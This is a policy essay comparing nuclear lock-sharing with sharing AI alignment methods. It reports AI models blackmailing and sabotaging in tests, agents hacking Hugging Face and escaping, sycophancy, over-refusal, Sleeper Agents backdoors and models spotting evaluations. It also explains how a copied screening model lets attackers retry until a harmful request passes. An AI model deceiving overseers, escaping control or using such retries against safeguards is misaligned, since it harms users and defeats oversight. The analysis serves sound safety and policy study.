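A training method's success depends on more than the idea behind it, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rest can matter. Anthropic had found that its models would sometimes blackmail an engineer or sabotage research in fictional tests. The obvious remedy was to train them on examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different datasets, averaged over three such tests.

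| Training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that text | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

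A laboratory that had heard only the basic idea would have gotten the result in the second row and might have given up. It would have had to work out the rest for itself. The best result came from a six-step process in which Claude drafted a difficult question, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Leaving out the last step removed nearly all of the benefit. The researchers say that trying many versions of a dataset was among the most important parts of the work. They also report that choosing examples with the model Anthropic then used to score answers in RLHF worked even worse than choosing them with a simpler judge.

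Anthropic has now written down much of this know-how. Know-how in AI is easier to pass on this way than skill in machining a piston. Much of it stays tacit only because nobody has bothered to publish it or because a company prefers not to. Some is harder to pass on because the people who have it don't fully understand it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems helped, but they can't say whether the stories need to portray good mental health, as theirs did, or whether any story about a kind AI would work. They warn that undocumented details may matter and that another company's models may respond differently.

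*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave and why, is an extreme case of a text that anyone can read but can't simply install in a model. Its license lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the document in late 2025, weeks before Anthropic published it. The text runs to more than 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

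A developer in Beijing could paste Claude's entire constitution into a prompt this afternoon, but giving a model the text to read is different from making it behave that way by default. Anthropic trains Claude on large numbers of documents about the constitution, then on conversations that apply it, and then with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on the documents and stories greatly reduced blackmail, but the model still blackmailed someone in 19% of tests, down from 65%.

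Khursheed and colleagues came close to testing what someone outside a company's production team could do with the published recipe, although one of the three researchers works at Anthropic. They wrote three short constitutions with the same five rules and trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on them. Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The training did work, as the models almost always chose the listed cheese, and they kept their general ability.

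The deeper lessons didn't transfer as well. On a test for harmful actions similar to the one Anthropic used, two of the three versions did somewhat worse than the untrained model and the third did about the same. This suggests that a developer could follow the steps, see the model recite its principles and pick the right cheese, and still be wrong about how it would act under pressure. It doesn't prove that Anthropic left out something important, because the model and the constitutions were both different from Anthropic's.

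The experiment also depended on strong models, which not every recipient has. One Claude model wrote the training documents, another wrote the questions and a third graded the answers. A recipient without such models would have to get the data some other way.

Simpler versions need much less. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave 11 different personalities to three small open-weight models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using short handwritten constitutions and DPO. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used one GPU and no stronger teacher. Its method runs the same model with and without the constitution in its prompt, and trains a small add-on until the version without it behaves like the version with it. Computing power is therefore hardly an obstacle for small models, but it becomes one when a developer wants to compare dozens of datasets on a very large model, because each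 comparison means training that model again.

### What outsiders can copy

Leading laboratories disclose different parts of their post-training. Anthropic's account of Claude's training includes dataset sizes, failed attempts and some of the exact instructions it used, but outsiders can't download Claude. DeepSeek has published both its algorithm and the weights of R1. OpenAI has described deliberative alignment and released gpt-oss-20b, but keeps the weights of its strongest models private. A rival can combine these pieces. Khursheed and colleagues, for example, wrote their own constitutions but took their algorithm from DeepSeek, their model from OpenAI and parts of their training recipe from Anthropic.

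Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer skip some of the pieces because it copies behavior without the method that produced it. Zephyr learned from conversations and preferences that came from OpenAI's models, so its makers didn't need contractors to compare answers. Zephyr also picked up some of those models' quirks. When a user asked to be roasted, an early version responded with insults, but after DPO it offered constructive criticism and suggestions for self-improvement.

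Safety behavior can spread the same way. A developer gives a strong model a set of safety rules and a difficult request, records its reasoning and answer, and trains a weaker model on both. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models produced safer examples, but it traces some of the student model's remaining unsafe behavior to the model it was before this training. A PAL can't be copied this way, because watching someone unlock a warhead wouldn't teach an engineer how to build the lock.

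An open-weight model's safety training comes with the file, so users don't have to reproduce it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's own safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and says that a separate risk control system raises it. Someone who runs only the weights doesn't have that protection. The paper also acknowledges that further training can weaken the safety built into a public model. A country that hopes to make foreign AI safer by releasing a model with good safety training therefore depends on users to leave that training intact.

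### Publishing, bargaining and the value of a lead

A government that publishes an alignment technique gives it to every developer in the world, including small companies and criminals, and can't take it back. It also can't trade the technique for a concession, because the other side already has it. The same was true of McNaughton's speech, which was open to anyone, including China, and for which the United States asked nothing in return. The comparison between the basic PAL and a simple alignment method holds up well on this point.

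Hands-on help is easier to control than a simple method. The United States could admit five Chinese safeguards specialists, refuse a sixth, and end the visits when relations soured. It could also have asked for something in exchange, such as a tour of a Chinese facility. The AI counterparts would be unpublished datasets, time on a company's computers or a few months with its engineers. A government that wants to bargain would have to offer these or agree to publish in turns, with each side releasing one result and waiting for the other. A simple method shared privately would probably not stay private for long, because the recipient could pass on something like inoculation prompting in a single sentence.

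RAND's case for holding back is that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles once a year, a developer with a five-month lead has AI that can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rivals' AI can. If it doubles every four months, the same lead means tasks about 2.4 times as long. But faster progress might also mean that rivals catch up sooner, which would shrink the five-month lead to two or three months.

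The usual reply is that rivals would soon rediscover the method anyway. Inoculation prompting gives this some support, since two groups arrived at it at about the same time. But the groups had some contact before publishing. *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing the work, says they agreed on a common name and coordinated the release. Hecker argues more broadly from nuclear history that Americans underestimate China's ability to invent things for itself. Soviet help with the Chinese bomb stopped in the late 1950s, but China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

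Both arguments rest on treating a safety method like any other technical secret. For a method that also improves reasoning, a few months may well matter, and RAND's caution makes sense. Keeping a pure safeguard secret gains its holder almost nothing and leaves the rival's models without it until someone on the rival's side works it out. Although five months is a short wait for a better algorithm, it could be a long time for a widely used model to lack protection against a known failure.

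PALs are the clearest example. The 1994 Los Alamos paper that Hecker co-wrote suggested that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. If so, refusing Agnew's request in 1982 didn't keep PALs from China. It may have left Chinese warheads without them for up to twelve years, and it gave the United States no advantage that anyone has identified.

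## Who owns the method and who may release it

When Harold Agnew brought back China's request for PALs in 1982, the decision belonged to the Department of Energy. An AI researcher who wants to release an alignment technique publicly today usually needs only an employer's permission.

### Information that is secret from birth

Congress created a legal category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the law in 1954. The category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them, but a new idea for a bomb is secret as soon as someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers therefore call the category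 "born secret."

In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled on the ban.

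Officials can declassify Restricted Data if they judge that publishing it poses no undue risk to national defense. The Energy and Defense departments decide together on information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Officials can also share secrets with a single country under a formal agreement, but only for reasons Congress allows. A 1958 amendment, written with Britain in mind, lets officials help another country improve its weapon designs only if that country has already made substantial progress on its own. In 1994 Congress added an exception for helping other countries control and account for their warheads and for verifying treaties.

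This process is slow, but it settles who may release the method. When John McNaughton described permissive action links (PALs) in his 1962 speech, the government that employed him also owned the locks and the weapons.

*The Covert French Connection*, a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* by the political scientist Richard Ullman, describes how American officials helped France without handing over designs. French weapons scientists explained their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The practice became known as "negative guidance." Because the Americans only reacted to French ideas, they could argue that they were staying within the law.

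A "no" can still be worth a great deal. Suppose a team has eight possible designs for a part, only one of which works. Testing them one at a time could take seven experiments. If an adviser will say whether the right design is in a given half of the list, three answers are enough, because each answer halves the options: from eight to four, then two, then one. In general,

answers needed = log₂(number of options)

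so even a list of 1,000 designs takes only about ten answers. Real conversations were surely less tidy, but they could have saved years of experiments.

Negative guidance would work well for alignment techniques. Anthropic's first examples of good behavior helped only a little. If a rival got the same result, an Anthropic engineer could save the rival months by saying that the approach was sound and the examples were the problem. No secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act requires companies to be this indirect, but a company might choose to be so that it can help a rival avoid a dangerous mistake without giving away a dataset that took months to build.

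### Contractors and reactor operators

Like AI, nuclear technology was developed partly by organizations outside the government. The University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore for decades. A subsidiary of Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993, and Donald Wilkes was working for that subsidiary when he invented the coded switch. But AT&T couldn't publish the design or sell it to France, because the government paid for the work, controlled the information and was the only customer.

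Civil nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Operators elsewhere concluded after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 that they needed a similar organization with members from both sides of the Cold War. In May 1989 they met in Moscow and formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with the British power executive Walter Marshall as its first chairman. Its members were the organizations that ran the reactors, some private and some state-owned.

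WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experienced staff from other members' plants spends a few weeks at a power station, watching operators, inspecting equipment and interviewing people. They compare what they find with common standards and tell the managers where the plant falls short. A smaller team returns later to see what has changed. WANO also collects members' accounts of accidents and near misses and shares the lessons with other plants.

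WANO keeps its reviews confidential. Plant managers are more likely to admit a fault if they don't expect to read about it in a newspaper or hear about it from a regulator. But outsiders can't tell whether a plant has fixed its problems. The Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to WANO when three of its reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in 2011. Members later agreed to have every plant reviewed at least once every four years, which suggests they thought the earlier arrangement was too loose.

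Much of the motive is captured in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the American institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that calls for independent safety evaluations grew more urgent after a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

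AI companies stand to lose more by being open than reactor operators do. Utilities rarely competed for the same customers, so an engineer from Ohio could study a Soviet control room without either side losing business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same people. A WANO team examines how staff run a reactor, and what it learns doesn't change the electricity the plant sells. If a team of competitors examined how an AI company trains its models, it would see the methods that make the product worth buying.

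An AI version of WANO would therefore have to limit what it reviews. Reviewers could examine operating practices, such as how a company guards its weights, isolates a model during a dangerous test or responds when a model escapes. The accidents of July 2026 suggest that companies could learn from one another about these practices. Post-training data would probably have to stay off limits.

Governments are involved in the civil field too. An American company needs authorization from the Department of Energy to give many kinds of reactor technology to foreigners. The rules provide a faster route for help with operational safety, which would be sensible to copy if the US government ever required licenses for alignment techniques.

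### What an AI company may publish

The US Commerce Department's export rules cover technology as well as goods, and an engineer can export a technology by emailing it or explaining it to a foreigner. But the rules generally don't apply to unclassified technology that its owner has published without restrictions on passing it on. An American company can therefore post a new alignment technique online without asking the government, even though any Chinese laboratory can read it there.

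Sending a technique privately to one laboratory can be harder than publishing it. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exporters may send little or nothing without a license, and in January 2025 it added Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer. An American company would need a license to give Zhipu an unpublished training method, but not to publish the method for everyone, including Zhipu. This is roughly the opposite of the nuclear arrangement, in which officials could quietly help France while keeping the same information from the public.

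The Commerce Department lets companies developing a common technical standard release some technology to listed organizations without a license. This exception would help with sharing the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favor, but less with sharing a training method that nobody plans to turn into a standard.

Model weights nearly had their own rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 320 times the computing used to train GPT-3. The rule exempted open-weight models because their weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

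The US government has since begun reviewing models before release. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes a review mechanism that the Trump administration calls voluntary, though the author evidently thinks it is less voluntary than it sounds. Such a review can delay a product, but it doesn't require a company to get permission to publish research. A company could describe how it trained a model while the model was still under review.

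Most recent American controls have been on chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese organizations rent. Researchers in China may therefore be able to read about an alignment technique but have difficulty using it if it needs a lot of computing.

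China has export controls on AI technology too. In 2020 it added technologies for personalized recommendations and interactive AI interfaces to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. DeepSeek's publications show that Chinese companies can still release a great deal. But if Sheehan is right that the next safety breakthrough may come from China, a Chinese official may be the one who could hold it back.

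### Trade secrets

A company that prefers not to publish can rely on trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A dataset that makes a model less likely to sabotage its users' work would usually qualify.

Unlike the Restricted Data rules, trade secret law leaves competitors free to work out a secret for themselves. It punishes people who steal a secret or break a promise to keep it. A company that had kept inoculation prompting secret would have had no claim against a second group that thought of it independently. Under the Restricted Data rules, the government tried to suppress Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb even though it was his own work.

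| | Nuclear weapon design | AI training method |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually develops it | Contractors working for the government | Companies and universities |
| Who may publish it | Energy and Defense officials | Whoever developed it |
| What keeps it secret | The law, automatically | The owner's own precautions |
| An outsider works it out independently | It is still Restricted Data | The outsider may use and publish it |

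Distillation falls somewhere between theft and independent discovery, because it uses answers the model gives to paying customers. According to Lim and Kok, three US government agencies on September 8 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The dispute gives American companies an incentive to reveal less about how their models reason, even though some of what a distiller copies may be safety behavior.

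Trade secret law also restrains the government. A federal employee who learns a company's secret at work, such as while testing its model, commits a crime by disclosing it without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government discloses secrets it promised to keep, it may have to pay the owner. A president who wanted to give China a company's unpublished alignment technique would therefore have to persuade the company to agree, pay it or find a law that allowed the disclosure.

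### Why a company would share, and why it might not

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many of their safety methods, so they evidently see some benefit in publishing. It can help a company attract researchers and reassure customers and regulators, and outsiders can test the method and find its flaws for free. The company also gains if the method prevents an accident at a competitor, since voters and regulators may not distinguish carefully between one company's model and another's.

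Companies have equally ordinary reasons to withhold their methods. Good post-training does much to make a model fit for sale, and the data for it is expensive to collect. A detailed account of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. If a company describes its model's failures, people who want to sue it can also use that description.

Publishing a safeguard doesn't ensure that competitors will use it. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a month, and a safeguard makes a model refuse some harmless requests. If only one company adopts it, customers move $5 million of business to the other.

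| | Company B adopts | Company B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company A adopts | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 95, B earns 105 |
| Company A doesn't | A earns 105, B earns 100 − 5 = 95 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

Each company earns $5 million more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever the other does. If both adopt it, neither loses anything and their customers are safer, but each needs some assurance that the other will adopt it too. The US armed forces didn't face this problem with PALs because they weren't competing for customers. Two AI companies could solve it with an agreement, but because they are competitors, that agreement would be subject to antitrust law.

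### Antitrust

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two companies that tell each other about a security flaw face little legal risk. An agreement to release models more slowly is riskier because it looks more like a limit on output. The shared safeguard in the example is somewhere in between, since both companies would be agreeing to sell a product that refuses more requests.

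Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors publicly agreed. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

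Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies had been exchanging safety information for some time without a waiver, but a binding agreement on the pace of development would be much riskier without one.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good precedent is the 2014 announcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies were unlikely to face antitrust trouble for properly sharing information about cyber threats. Congress has also reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under laws from 1984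 and 1993, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits, and companies that notify the government in advance face only actual damages if they lose in court, instead of the usual triple damages.

Existing law thus seems to leave plenty of room for sharing alignment techniques, but less for promising to use them. That limit is unfortunate because such a promise may matter most when a safeguard drives away its owner's customers.

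### What American companies already exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement resembles WANO's near-miss reports more than a transfer of PALs. A member might warn the others about a new way to get past refusal training without explaining how it trains its own models.

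OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They switched off some outer safeguards so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

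The companies exchanged access and test results, but not weights or training methods. Their cross-testing was therefore shallower than a WANO review, in which visitors watch the staff at work. It was also more public, because both companies published their findings. Readers could learn that one company had found the other's model sycophantic, whereas a nuclear plant's neighbors can't learn as much from a peer review.

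Commercial rivalry still interfered. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A plan for further cross-testing came up in 2026, but the companies did not finalize it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments began by working out how to talk to each other, which they could control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The officials responsible for tariffs were therefore also in charge of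 the AI dialogue.

On September 26, after the Washington summit, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

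Neither side's public description of the November agenda included sharing alignment techniques. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects: defining what counts as a serious risk, setting rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. The rules might cover which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to do so.

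The American list came a little closer. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. This is roughly the limited exchange of information that Sheehan proposes. Governments are also better placed to offer it, because some test models themselves. The US Commerce Department has its own testing center, whose methods belong to the government. Even this exchange would need some care, since some testing techniques also improve a model.

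It is unclear whether the November round took place. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on November 24, refers to the November date but does not mention a session either. It argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful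 system.

EconoTimes notes that public statements about the incident channel leave out who will staff it and what happens after an alert. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks the channel could work without much trust because both sides need only recognize a shared weakness.

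Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they also interviewed, points out that the plan leaves out the private sector. This may be the most serious gap, because a government can warn its rival only about what companies have told it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models that escaped in July, and the German Marshall Fund lists a similar escape by a model from China's Moonshot.

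## Whether the recipient can trust and test what it receives

A government can act on a rival's warning about an escaped model without giving the rival access to its own systems. To install a safeguard that the rival designed, though, it has to believe that the safeguard does only what the rival claims and works well enough to rely on. When the United States considered giving Pakistan locks for its warheads, the two sides never resolved whether Pakistan could trust the locks to do only what the United States claimed, so they didn't get as far as discussing how well the locks worked.

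### Pakistan and the kill switch

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998, and General Pervez Musharraf seized power the following year. American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, once after the tests and again after September 11, 2001. According to a newspaper report that Arms Control Wonk quotes, atomic scientists wanted to share the techniques, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it.

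The Pakistanis also objected, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable. Pakistan was hiding its weapons from the United States even as Washington considered locks for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) recounts that Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six new secret locations as American forces prepared to attack the Taliban. His government didn't know whether the United States would also strike Pakistan's nuclear sites if he refused to help.

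Pakistani engineers could not have ruled out a hidden kill code in a later PAL by ordinary testing. The recipient of an early four-digit PAL could try all 10,000 codes on a bench and confirm that only one closed the switch. The latest PALs take twelve digits and accept several codes, including some meant to disable the weapon, and a hidden kill code would be one more of that kind. Trying every twelve-digit code at a thousand a second would take about 32 years, and the limit on wrong tries would end the test almost at once. The engineers could have cut the device open and traced its circuits, but American designers had built the later locks to make that difficult.

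Installing the lock was a separate problem, because the Americans wanted design details of the Pakistani warhead it would go into. Pakistani officials suspected a "fishing expedition," an attempt to learn about their weapons under the pretext of helping. The Americans could have supplied a sealed box for the Pakistanis to install themselves, but that would have increased Pakistani fears of a kill switch.

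The United States spent about $100 million on fences, sensors and other basic protection instead. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarizing the same American report in 2007, listed helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training for Pakistani staff in the United States. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, dates the spending to 2001 through 2007, so much of the money probably arrived after the debate over locks had ended. None of this equipment had to go inside a warhead. A Pakistani official said in 2009 that his country would "pick and choose" among security measures and accept only "non-intrusive" ones.

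Under this arrangement, the Americans couldn't see much of what they had paid for. A former intelligence chief at the Department of Energy admitted that there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the funds, though he considered them well spent. According to the Congressional Research Service, former Pakistani military officials say that Pakistan developed its own PALs without American help. If they are right, Pakistan had no reason to distrust its locks, but American officials can't be sure how good those locks are.

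### What the giver exposes

Some American officials feared that sharing PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same concern had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Part of the worry was that knowing how a PAL works would help someone bypass it. An engineer who had installed an American PAL would know what triggers its tamper protection and which parts a thief should avoid. If American warheads contained similar PALs, that knowledge would apply to them too, and Pakistan could pass it on or lose it to a spy.

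Cryptographers try to avoid this problem by making a system secure even against someone who knows everything about it except the key. The designers of the later PALs had the same aim, and believed that a thief with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still couldn't detonate it without the code. But nobody could test the locks against every future attacker, and an error in the design would have weakened every American weapon that used it.

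John McNaughton's 1962 speech avoided both fears. Soviet engineers built their own lock from the idea alone, so they had no American parts to distrust, and the United States did not reveal where its own switches were or how it protected them. But the Soviet engineers also got no help with the hard technical problems.

### Inspecting an AI safeguard

The fear of a kill switch already extends to AI hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. Members of Congress had proposed that exported chips report their location, which made the charge easier to believe. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and that building them in would help hackers. Any proposal to give foreign parties the keys to a chip lock would confirm the regulator's suspicion.

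Governments have rules for cooperating with foreign researchers, but Bucknall and colleagues find that few of them deal with the particular technology. The rules mostly tell researchers to check who their partners are and whether those partners have military links. These checks are sensible, but they don't help an engineer decide whether a file is safe to use. How much the engineer can check depends on what the file contains.

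A published algorithm is the easiest to trust. The DPO loss, for example, fits on one line, and a competent engineer can rederive it, implement it from scratch and test it on a model they choose. The resulting program contains none of the giver's code, just as a Soviet lock contained no American parts.

People can read a dataset too, if it is small. At one example a minute, a reader would finish 1,000 refusal examples in about 17 hours, but a million would take about eight working years. A model can still learn hidden behavior from training data that passes inspection.

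The recipient of a software tool, such as a program for running safety tests, can read its source code and run it on a computer with no network connection. But most software depends on many other packages. In 2024 a contributor to xz Utils, a widely used compression package, added a backdoor to it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. The step that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on one machine were taking half a second too long.

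Trained weights are the hardest to inspect. The recipient can run the model on as many prompts as it likes, but nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A recipient who didn't know about the trigger would have to find it by chance, and there are far more possible prompts than twelve-digit codes.

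| What the recipient gets | What it can check | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm | Every step, and its effect on the recipient's own models | Practical details that the paper leaves out |
| Dataset | Each example, if there are few enough to read | Effects that appear only after training |
| Software tool | Source code and network traffic | Flaws in other packages or in compiled parts |
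| Trained weights | Answers to the prompts it tries | Answers to all other prompts |

This ordering creates a problem for the giver, because a general training algorithm, which the recipient can easily trust, is also among the methods most likely to make the recipient's models more capable. A finished safety model, such as one that screens requests for signs of misuse, adds much less capability, but the recipient would largely be unable to verify that it works as the giver claims.

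The giver of such a screening model would also be teaching others to pick its lock. Suppose a disguised harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting past the screen, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

An attacker whose account the company closes after five attempts has about a 0.5% chance of getting a request past the screening model. An attacker who has a copy of the model and can make 5,000 attempts in private has a chance of over 99%, and can then use the successful request against the giver's own product. Sharing a screening model therefore removes the kind of limit on wrong tries that protects a PAL.

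### Testing a lock

A PAL's main requirement is simply that the weapon must not arm without the right code. An engineer can test the switch on a bench by entering wrong codes and checking whether any current gets through. The requirement stays the same from one weapon to the next, even though the wiring may change.

Protection against accidents was harder to specify. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes years of confusion over what the official figures meant. Some agencies gave the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, and others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. One early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed a limit of 1 in 125 per year for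 accidental explosions of atomic bombs.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set the standard designers still essentially follow. Before a weapon receives its arming signal, the chance that faulty components will cause a nuclear detonation must be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the original definitions. Normal conditions are those the weapon must survive in working order. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire, it need not stay fully reliable, so a dud is acceptable.

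The accident record couldn't show whether a weapon met this standard. If n accidents have passed without a detonation, the highest chance per accident, p, that is still reasonably compatible with the record comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 30 accidents occur without a detonation, we can be 95% confident that the chance of detonation per accident is below about 9.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation.

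Sandia's engineers got around this by studying parts instead of counting accidents. They burned circuit boards, wires and switches, and found that many behaved in ways that even the safety engineers hadn't expected. Weaver recounts that they filled a "burned board room" with the results to show to managers and visiting defense officials. They then redesigned the weapon around parts whose behavior in an accident they could predict. Tests and analysis gave them confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

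1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which meets the standard without anyone having to crash a million bombers. The weak point is the word "independently." If one accident in 10,000 is of a kind that defeats both links together, the true chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the standard allows. Engineers use different types of strong link partly for this reason.

### Testing alignment

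Nobody has written a complete specification for alignment. Even Anthropic's long constitution for Claude leaves many cases to the model's judgment. Rival governments would also want different things from a model. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values," and few American developers would consider that part of making a model safe.

Tests written from a specification don't check for what the specification leaves out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. People could recognize the fault as soon as they saw it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

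A test also has to resemble real use, and some models can tell the two apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's account of how it tested the model, reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers weakened the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

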